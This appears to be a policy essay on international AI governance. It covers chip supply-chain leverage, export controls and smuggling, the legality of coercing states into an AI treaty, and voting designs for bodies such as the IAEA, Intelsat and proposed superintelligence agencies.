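| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States | Either country's companies could replace some of the other's sales |
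| Rare earths and some other critical minerals | Mostly Chinese refiners | China | Other countries can build refineries, though slowly |

The United States can influence steps in the chip supply chain that its own companies don't perform, and no other government has comparable reach across the chain. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, it claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American software and tools, so Washington can press TSMC or a Korean memory maker not to supply a particular customer.

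China's minerals give it some power to retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. Within weeks, China and the United States each agreed to suspend some of their measures for a year. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, complained in a speech at the Hudson Institute that opponents were using dependency "as a leash", a description that would fit American chip controls about as well.

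Helberg runs Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, describes reliable supply as necessary for its signatories' economic security. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries in the initiative after a June 2026 summit, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean thinks the initiative is worthwhile, but lists the criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

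On 15 November 2026 part of this group signed the San Francisco Declaration. The ten signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Britain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Early reports counted nine, leaving out Singapore. The signatories promised to protect AI technologies that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage, and to set up five working groups.

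Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important governments in the table, were not among the ten signatories. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, relaying the Financial Times, reported that the Dutch, the Germans, the Swedes and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. The declaration also commits its signatories to fairly little. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) finds that it leaves open how governments will carry it out. The declaration does not offer chips in return for safety rules. At most, it is a start on the agreement among suppliers that such an offer would need.

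### Could allies pressure the United States?

Most proposals assume that the United States will apply the pressure. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project considers the reverse, in which smaller democracies use threats to obtain a share of control over an American project. They would form a coalition first and then negotiate with Washington together. Forethought lists several things that they could threaten:

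- to withhold chips, lithography machines or other equipment from the United States, or to supply China instead;
- to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects;
- to close their markets to American AI products;
- to build a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", and perhaps to race faster, cut corners on safety or sell model weights to China;
- to buy as many chips as they can and use them only in a joint project;
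- in the case of some countries, to launch cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, or even to go to war.

Forethought accepts that many of these threats seem far-fetched today. It expects governments to behave differently if they believe that superintelligence is close and that whoever builds it could take away all their power. It adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would ask for little and the United States would keep a majority of the votes.

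The allies' threat to withhold lithography machines has force because no American company makes a substitute for ASML's most advanced ones. But ASML builds their light sources in San Diego, so a Dutch embargo would invite an American one that could halt ASML's production. Machines already installed would also keep working for a while. If the US government thought it was a year from superintelligence, losing deliveries that would help only in later years might not change its mind. Losing access to the allies' workers and markets could matter sooner, though democratic governments would find it hard to stop scientists from taking jobs abroad.

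These threats would be more useful if allies demanded less. Allies could plausibly withhold some cooperation until Washington gave them secure access to models, which they had good reason to want after the withdrawal of June 2026. They would have much more trouble forcing the United States into a project that it thought would end its lead.

### Why pressure leaks and fades

#### Smuggling

Chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Center for a New American Security).

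A rough calculation gives a sense of what such numbers mean for a treaty. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run at the limit of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose takes

10^24 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 days of work for one chip. A thousand chips could finish in a month. Export controls that let through even one smuggled chip in a hundred, on the 2024 estimate, would therefore supply more than enough for a prohibited run. They would do far better against frontier projects of the present kind, which need many times more computing power and occupy buildings that satellites can see.

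Governments can improve enforcement. In August 2026 the US State Department invited bids for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that would use encrypted shipping records and AI to pick out suspicious consignments. It proposed to spend up to $50 million, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract. A registry like Belfield's would help more, because inspectors could ask an owner to produce a particular chip instead of searching for it at a border.

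#### Self-sufficiency

Each time a state uses a threat, it gives the target a reason to become less vulnerable to it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korea's chipmakers needed. The South Korean government paid companies to develop supplies at home, and Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese goods. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but the episode left its suppliers with new competitors, even though the two countries were American allies with close economic ties.

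China is doing the same on a much larger scale. The MIRI team says China is trying to reproduce every step of the chip supply chain but is progressing slowly because the machines are so complex. InternetUA also relays estimates from analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, who think the two countries are moving towards parity in AI and that China could lead in large language models by 2030. If so, a treaty that relies on keeping chips from China can work only for a limited time. A treaty that includes China would be much stronger, since outsiders would then have no other obvious source of chips or the machines to make them.

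#### The cost to the supplier

When the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its stronger H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. An outsider could reasonably conclude that American export restrictions were open to negotiation.

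Barrett describes a successful threat to impose a kind of punishment that, by his account, harms only its target. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

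He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, whose members could suspend a rule-breaker's right to trade emission permits. Suspending a large buyer would lower the price for all the sellers, who would then have reason to object. A chip embargo is like the Kyoto case because it takes a large customer away from the companies that have to carry it out. Members could share the loss, for example by buying chips for their own public data centres. A supplier will bear more of the loss alone if it thinks the outsider's training runs endanger it.

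#### Resentment

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese government newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security and of blockading the AI supply chain. The newspaper would probably object to any arrangement of this kind, but some countries that belong to neither camp are receptive to the complaint.

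According to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of Pax Silica and a related statement on AI that they could not also join China's rival framework. Such a demand makes joining less attractive, because members must give up whatever China was offering. It also deepens the division between the two blocs. A coalition built to exclude China is an awkward starting point for an agreement to limit frontier AI, which needs China as a member.

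Barrett also asks who has the right to decide what another state should do. When Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry because they wanted it discussed in the General Assembly, where they each have a vote. Outsiders would find a penalty easier to accept if they had helped write the standard behind it and could avoid the penalty by meeting that standard without joining. Both the ozone treaty and Forethought's plan let outsiders avoid penalties this way.

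### How far the law allows economic pressure

International law forbids states to intervene by coercion in matters that another state may decide for itself, and AI regulation is normally one of those matters. But the rule leaves a lot of room for economic pressure. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States did not breach the customary rule against intervention when it imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua, ended economic aid and cut the country's sugar quota by 90%. A state is generally free to stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise.

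The United States had promised otherwise in a friendship treaty with Nicaragua, and the Court found that the embargo violated it. Some governments would also permit less economic pressure than the Court's general rule does. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration condemns economic measures meant to make another state give up the exercise of its sovereign rights. No court has said precisely how severe economic pressure must be to become unlawful. A refusal to sell frontier chips seems fairly safe under the Nicaragua judgment. An embargo on food or medicine, imposed to make a government sign an AI treaty, would be much harder to defend.

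Trade agreements are the tighter constraint. The WTO's rules generally forbid its members to ban exports or to favour one member over another. An AI treaty could not release its members from the duties they owe to outsiders in the WTO. They would have to rely on an exception, most likely the one for essential security interests in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It covers, among other things, action taken during an emergency in international relations and trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.

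The United States has long maintained that each government alone decides when the security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit. It held that a state has wide discretion over its security interests but must act in good faith, and that a panel can check whether an emergency exists. China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, but a ruling might have had little effect. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, so a losing state can block a judgment by appealing.

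Members could most easily argue that the exception covers a ban on selling advanced chips, because the chips have military uses. They would find it harder to justify an import ban on ordinary goods designed with uncertified AI, and hardest to justify a uniform tariff like the one Nordhaus proposed, which he recognised would require changes to trade law.

### When the threat is force

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. When governments negotiated the Convention, a group of developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments objected that this might open almost any hard bargain to challenge. The conference left Article 52 limited to force and adopted a separate declaration condemning the other kinds of pressure. A state that joined an AI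 treaty because it could not otherwise get chips would therefore still be bound by it.

A state that joined because others had threatened to bomb its data centres might not be bound by the treaty. Its consent would be void from the start, and unlike consent obtained by fraud, it could not be made valid by the state's later acceptance. The treaty would remain in force among the other members, but a later government of the coerced state could declare that the country had never belonged and so did not need to follow the rules for leaving.

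The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues comes close to the line between voluntary and forced membership because it provides for attacks on outsiders. People can reasonably disagree about whether such a treaty is still voluntary.

Defenders of the agreement can say that joining is voluntary. No clause requires a state to ratify, and an outsider that trains no dangerous models may lose its supply of chips but would not face attack. Members that break the central rule face the same escalation as outsiders that do, so the threat depends on what a state builds, not on whether it has signed. Defenders can also argue that, if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a government that builds superintelligence is risking the lives of people in every other country without their consent.

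Critics can reply that the outsider has to obey the treaty's main rule either way, and that by staying out it only loses the benefits and some voice that members get. The rule that a treaty cannot bind outsiders would mean very little if members could enforce the treaty on them with missiles. Members would also be acting on their own judgement of how dangerous a project was. Governments disagree about that, and have been wrong about other countries' weapons before.

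The defenders seem right about everything in the treaty except the ban on superintelligence, because duties such as admitting inspectors and registering chips would apply only to states that had accepted them. The critics seem right about the ban, which would in practice bind every state. It would be more honest to defend the ban as a rule that some states impose on the others because they think the danger justifies it.

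That defence would still need a legal basis. The UN Charter permits force with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The members' treaty could not authorise force against an outsider that never agreed to it. The Security Council could, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

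## How votes are divided to attract members

A state that joins an agreement freely will want to know how often the other members could outvote it. The United States or China would worry that a majority of weaker states could restrict its AI companies. A smaller state would worry that one member will win every vote. It might still join for chips or money, but its vote would never change the result. The founders can't reassure both by handing out more votes, because raising one member's share of the votes lowers another's.

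### Equal votes

Under the simplest rule, which follows from the legal equality of states, each member has one vote and a majority decides. In a body with as many members as the United Nations (193), the United States and China would together hold about 1% of the votes.

Great powers have accepted equal votes in at least one security agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives each member one vote in its conference. In 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, with Russia voting against. Wasil and colleagues cite the suspension as the penalty for using chemical weapons and failing to comply with inspections. Russia and the United States accepted equal votes partly because the convention's text sets the central ban, so the conference mostly votes on how to carry it out. An AI body would probably have to decide far more after the agreement was made, including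 which training runs to allow, and losing such a vote could seriously harm a leading state's interests.

### Consensus and the autonomous weapons talks

When a body decides by consensus, any member can block a decision, so even a state that intends to accept very little can join without fear of being outvoted. The clearest recent example is the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

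The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Each of its five protocols covers one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a sixth, on autonomous weapons. Their plan gave an expert group twenty-five days of meetings in 2027 to produce a draft, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group for international law, expected the United States and Russia to insist on a form of consensus that gave each a veto.

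The conference that had to decide on the proposal met in Geneva from 16 November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of support at the halfway point. Over the next two days the majority gave way step by step, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts:

- By Thursday evening the main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
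- On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- That night the protocol became an "instrument", at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without one.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text still said "negotiate" and still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both.
- By half past three both had gone.

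The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They will not decide whether it will be binding until they have drafted it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Officials were more positive than campaigners. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the new process should identify which weapons the law already forbids and which it could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

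A two-thirds majority would have required 86 of the 128 members. The proposal would have passed easily if the 98 states that the campaign counted were all members and all voted in favour. The United States and Russia fought hard over a verb even though they could have stayed out of the protocol. They probably expected a widely accepted ban to make their weapons look illegitimate and to complicate operations with allies that had joined it.

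The majority can still negotiate a treaty outside this convention. Governments frustrated with the convention did so in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would have clearer rules than the Geneva talks are likely to produce, but the states furthest ahead in building the weapons would probably not join.

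Requiring consensus can also prevent members from updating rules they have already accepted. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on arms and on technology with military uses, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists. This would be a bigger problem for an AI agreement than for most others, since a list of restricted chips goes out of date quickly.

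Requiring consensus is less of an obstacle when an agreement has fewer members. The commission that oversaw the New START nuclear treaty consisted only of the United States and Russia, and neither could have been bound without its consent anyway. The same reasoning applies to the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose for their superintelligence treaty, in which the United States and China would each have a veto. That arrangement becomes harder to defend as other states join, because either of the two countries can block any decision.

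### Reserved seats

Large organisations usually leave routine decisions to a smaller council. Founders can promise permanent seats on it to the states whose cooperation they most need, and let the other states compete for the remaining seats.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. Thirteen go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. Each governor has one vote. An ordinary question takes 18 votes if everyone is present, so the 22 elected members could outvote the other thirteen. Choosing a director general takes two-thirds of the board, or 24 votes, so the thirteen could block a candidate if they voted together. They seldom would, since they include the United States, Russia and China.

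In February 2006 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The nuclear powers can tolerate majority voting on the board because the agency only inspects and reports. Sanctions are up to the Security Council, where five of them have a veto. A leading state would find it much harder to join an AI agency that decided by majority and could itself cut off a state's chips.

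The OPCW's conference elects all 41 members of its Executive Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the seats among regions and normally reserves some in each region for the states with the largest chemical industries. These states therefore nearly always have a seat, although the treaty doesn't name them.

The council's role in surprise inspections is more unusual. Any member can demand an inspection in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within twelve hours. Blocking it takes 31 of the 41 votes, so it proceeds if any eleven council members don't vote against it. The drafters protected inspections more by making them the default than they could have by redistributing seats.

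### A council of fifteen

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a draft treaty against superintelligence. The treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference, in which every member has one vote, and a fifteen-seat Executive Council. Article III reserves five of the council's seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The conference would elect the other ten by region for two-year terms.

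These numbers match the Security Council's, but the voting rules are very different. Each member of the new council has one vote, and none has a veto. Approving a surprise inspection takes a simple majority, and appointing or recalling the agency's director-general takes two-thirds. If all fifteen members vote, eight can send inspectors into an American data centre over the objection of the United States. The ten elected members make up exactly two-thirds, so they could appoint a director-general even if all five permanent members voted against it.

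Under the draft, an inspection goes ahead only if a majority votes for it, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority votes against it. To block an inspection under the draft, a government hiding a training run would need to keep eight members from voting yes, which is far easier than finding the 31 no votes needed under the Convention.

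Small and middle-sized states would benefit from this council, but the leading AI states might object. Contributions would follow a scale derived from the UN's, under which the United States and China together currently pay about 42% of the regular budget. Unless the council set a low ceiling on contributions, the two could pay a similar share of the agency's budget while holding two of the fifteen votes. The reserved seats also reflect the outcome of the Second World War. Britain, France and Russia would have permanent seats, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies the chip supply chain depends on, would have to stand for election.

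The United States and China seem more likely to sign MIRI's other draft, which gives each of them a veto. The fifteen-member council would be more likely to act once it existed, because no single government could block action against itself.

### Intelsat's interim terms

Weighted voting gives more votes to members that pay more, use more or matter more in some other way. The best-known example involving a new and strategically important technology is Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's history and recommends it as one model for AI.

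In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global communications satellite system alone. It wanted partners because it was competing with the Soviet Union for prestige and for influence in developing countries, and a system imposed from Washington would have helped with neither. It also feared that AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. And it needed other governments to allow ground stations and to set aside radio frequencies through an international body in which each country had one vote.

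In August 1962 Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with some directors appointed by the President. Within a month, American officials had decided not to negotiate through the United Nations or with developing countries, which they expected to demand one vote per state. They dealt with western Europe instead, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans, who bargained as a bloc, considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

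The result was an interim agreement, signed on 20 August 1964 and printed in Britain as Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). It gave each participant a quota that set its share of an estimated $200 million in costs, its share in the ownership of the satellites and its votes on the governing committee. A participant needed a quota of at least 1.5% for its own seat, though those with smaller quotas could combine them to reach that figure. Comsat represented the United States and managed the system.

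Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%, based on estimates of telephone traffic, and the guaranteed minimum at 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent. The agreement limited later joiners to 17% of the quotas and reduced everyone else's in proportion, so a starting share of 60.1% could have fallen to 0.83 × 60.1 = 49.9%. A start of 61% would give a minimum of 50.6%, so 60.1 may be a slip for 61. The difference matters because the Americans wanted to keep their majority however many members joined.

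That majority was enough for ordinary decisions, provided that the quorum included members other than the largest who together held at least 8.5 percentage points of the votes. On fourteen listed subjects, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and the price of using the system, a decision needed a total equal to the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points. The other members could never reach that total without the United States, so it had a veto, but it also needed other members' votes to pass a decision.

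Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them. The Europeans could therefore block a decision on the listed subjects if they stayed united, because the other three could not supply the 12.5 points required. For some decisions about the first two phases of the system, however, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement, which the three non-European allies could just meet. Europe could delay the first satellites for two months but not block them permanently, and the United States still needed allies to proceed. In practice the committee took most of its decisions unanimously.

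### Joining first and bargaining later

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months. The permanent arrangements had to let every member contribute to general policy. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position.

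Joining early also brought immediate benefits. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Their companies could expect contracts roughly in proportion to the members' quotas if they matched the best offer on price and quality. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the system reached every continent in 1969. A European government that held out for better voting terms would have gone without these benefits while it waited, and it had no rival system to join.

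The renegotiation took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who became head of the American delegation at the end of 1969 and later chaired the conference, described it in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). He called the early Intelsat "very much a creature of the United States". Its membership had grown from eleven countries at the start to some 69 when the talks opened and 79 when they closed, and most of the newcomers wanted an international organisation instead of an American one. The breakthrough came in 1970 with a package of compromises from Japan and Australia, two of the allies that Washington had brought in to balance Europe.

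The new terms, in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in February 1973. No member of the Board of Governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the system. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors, which proportionally helped the smallest ones most. If the American share was 51% and there were nineteen other governors, each of them would gain 11 / 19 ≈ 0.58 percentage points. A governor with 2% of the votes would then have 29% more, while one with 10% would have about 6% more.

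If the board failed to reach unanimity on a substantive question, a decision could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second. Small countries could also get onto the board, because five or more from one region could share a governor even if their combined investment was tiny. Two larger bodies above the board gave each member one vote.

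The United States conceded other points too. Comsat kept managing the system for a six-year transition and then handed it over. Groups of countries could set up regional satellite systems, which Europe had wanted and the Americans had opposed. They had to submit their plans to Intelsat first, but its verdict on whether a plan would harm the organisation was only a recommendation.

The Europeans' patience worked, though it might not have. The interim agreement was to stay in force until a permanent one replaced it, so the United States could have kept its majority by prolonging the talks. Washburn thought Comsat's managers gave way because they saw that an organisation with so many members had to evolve. A government with a growing lead and no need for other countries' ground stations might not reach the same conclusion.

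Forethought recognises this risk for AI. The United States gave up later influence for control over early decisions because it expected to be weaker later. If AI widened its lead, it would have less reason to make that trade. But the United States depends on allies for chips and chip-making machines much more than it did for satellites, so they can bargain for better terms at the start. This bargaining could also make the first round slower than the two years Intelsat needed.

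### Double majorities

The Intelsat board's requirement of four governors was a mild example of a double majority, in which a decision has to pass two counts. The Montreal Protocol's fund uses a stronger one. Its executive committee has fourteen members, seven from developing countries and seven from the rest. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes overall and a majority within each half. Neither donors nor recipients can decide how to spend the money without the other group's agreement, which probably made the fund easier for both to accept.

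An AI agreement could count votes both by state and by advanced chips, so that a proposal would need support from, for example, most of the members and also from members that together hold most of the chips. The United States and China could each be confident that many small states would not overrule them, and the small states would know that the two could not decide everything between themselves. However, proposals would fail more often.

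### Measuring a vote

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. From 1958 the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, took some decisions by weighted voting. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed twelve of the seventeen votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote, 6% of the total, could change the result only if the other members cast exactly eleven votes in favour. That was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes.

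A voting-power index measures this. One of the most common is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it in the 1960s to criticise weighted voting in local government. For each member, it considers every possible way in which the others could vote yes or no:

power = (line-ups of the others in which the member's vote decides the result) / (all line-ups of the others)

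In a body with n members, the other members can combine yes and no votes in 2^(n − 1) ways. A member's power is the share of those combinations in which its own vote decides the result. Luxembourg's power was 0 because its vote could never decide the result. On the fifteen-member superintelligence council, a vote decides an ordinary question only when the other fourteen members split seven against seven. That happens in 3,432 of 16,384 combinations, so the United States, China and any elected member would each have a power of 21%.

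The index treats all line-ups as equally likely, although real alliances make some more likely than others. It also ignores power that doesn't come from votes, such as a large member's ability to walk out. It is still good at identifying votes that can never change the result.

### Who would control Intelsat for AGI?

Forethought borrowed from Intelsat's early rules when it designed "Intelsat for AGI", its proposed joint project. Equity, meaning ownership of the project, determines the votes:

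- The United States holds 52%.
- The other eight founders hold 15% together. They are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
- The plan reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, half of it in equal portions and half by population.
- The remaining 23% is for sale, in stages, to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries can vote.

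Forethought describes the balance it wants but does not work through the votes. The calculations below use its figures and are not its own.

On ordinary questions, which take a simple majority, the United States has 100% of the voting power, so no other member can affect the result. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, and this seems to be an ordinary question because the draft treaty does not list such approvals among its major decisions. The United States could apparently approve its own training run and refuse an ally's.

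Major decisions require two-thirds of the vote. These include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, which countries are in good standing, and what constraints to put on the AI's goals, such as that it must not be loyal to a single country. If all equity holders vote, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The United States and its eight founding allies together hold 67%, just enough to pass a decision. If the allies divide their 15% equally, all eight must agree for the founders to act without other members' votes.

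The United States needs less support from other members in a vote if some of the equity is nonvoting. The plan deliberately gives companies equity without votes. The reserve may carry no votes either, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment get seats on the governing board, and even India's portion would be only about 0.9% if every country qualified.

| Equity that votes | Votes counted | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
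|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserve | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the 23% for sale, if companies buy it | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the nine founders' | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the third case, sales to companies have turned an American majority into sole control. Companies would not have to buy the whole 23% for this to happen, since the United States reaches two-thirds of the vote once owners without votes hold 22 points. It could then remove the ban on an AI loyal to one country, or declare another country out of good standing, which would cut that country off from AI-related trade. The draft could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, whether voting or not. But company purchases would then make major decisions harder to pass, because the same 66.7 points would have to come from less voting equity.

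As another safeguard, Forethought's summary of the plan says major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five allies, whatever happened to the equity. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and mentions only the two-thirds vote share. This could be an oversight, but an allied government should not sign the text without the condition.

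The condition affects later joiners too. Suppose all the equity is voted, one state, perhaps China, buys the whole 23%, and the allies and the reserve countries each vote as a bloc. For each of the four voters, the other three can then vote for or against in eight possible combinations.

| Voter | Equity | Power under the two-thirds rule | Power with the founders' condition added |
|---|---|---|---|
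| United States | 52% | 75% | 50% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| State that buys 23% | 23% | 25% | 0% |
| Countries sharing the reserve | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Under the two-thirds rule, either the allies or the buyer can give the United States the extra votes it needs, so the two have equal power despite their unequal stakes. The reserve countries are too small to supply those votes alone, and their votes are unnecessary once another bloc has joined. Under the founders' condition, the United States and the allies need only each other's votes, so the buyer's 23% share gives it no power.

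The allies might not vote as a bloc. If the eight hold equal shares and vote separately, the founders' condition raises each ally's voting power from 2% to 10%. It lowers the United States' power from 71% to 27%, the buyer's from 29% to 9%, and the reserve's from 21% to 9%. These changes are smaller than under bloc voting but in the same direction. The condition protects the founding allies but makes membership less attractive to China, which Forethought hopes will buy in. China could still want a stake for the profits and access to chips, but the votes would give it little reason to buy one.

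Forethought proposes safeguards besides votes. The allies' leaders would have switches to shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. Unlike voting rules, these safeguards address the danger that the United States might take over the data centres on its own territory once it had AGI.

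Like the 1964 agreement, the draft is interim, and permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The allies of the 1960s could expect to be stronger at the second negotiation, but this time a project under American majority control could have built the most powerful technology in existence by then. Today's allies would therefore be wise to demand their safeguards in the first negotiation.

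### Shares instead of seats

A state could also seek influence without joining any organisation. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model called open global investment, in which private companies build AGI and anyone in the world, including governments, can buy shares in them. Each company's home country continues to regulate and tax it. A foreign state gains influence by owning shares, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund or public pension fund. The state needs no treaty or other state's consent to invest, and it can sell its shares when it likes.

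The model is easy for the United States to accept because the host country gives up almost nothing. Bostrom also sees an advantage in requiring both the company and the host government to favour a project before it can proceed. Foreign shareholders can vote on a company's directors but not on American law. Owning shares in Anthropic would not have let foreign governments stop Washington from ordering the company to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

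Influence on these terms is also expensive. One per cent of a company worth $1 trillion costs $10 billion, which many governments could not afford. Even that stake might buy no power, because a founder can hold special shares with a majority of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. The other shareholders then cannot change the result of an ordinary resolution, just as the allies cannot change the result on ordinary questions in Intelsat for AGI.

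Shareholders receive part of the profits, which may be the model's main attraction for states that would otherwise get nothing. This also gives shareholders a financial reason to want the company to grow. A government that has invested its citizens' pensions in AI companies might find it harder to vote, in another body, for a limit on what those companies can train.

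## How obligations change after a state has joined

A government that ratifies an agreement consents to the text as it stands, but a cap on AI training soon goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. If that continues, a cap of 10^24 operations would after two years permit a system that would have needed 9 × 10^24 at the start. Members would then have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 to keep the permitted level of ability the same.

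People who draft AI treaties expect thresholds to need revision after states have joined. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals, one of which would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. It also cites Heim and Koessler, who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Domestic laws can give this job to an official, as the EU's AI Act does with the EU's AI Office. States have no such official above them, so they must settle in the treaty itself how much future change they are accepting.

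### Amendments that members must accept

Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the members that accept it. The old text still applies between a member that has accepted the amendment and one that hasn't. This is the safest arrangement for a hesitant state, because joining commits it only to the existing text. But it can leave members bound by different versions of the treaty. If the United States accepted a lower cap and China did not, the old cap would still apply between them, so neither would have much reason to accept the lower cap first.

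An amendment to the Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so all parties remain bound by the same text. A single government can therefore block a change by doing nothing. This is workable because the convention contains general principles and no technical limits.

A middle course is to let an amendment take effect once a set share of the members, usually two-thirds, have accepted it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has long found this slow. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they adopted a new convention that incorporated these amendments.

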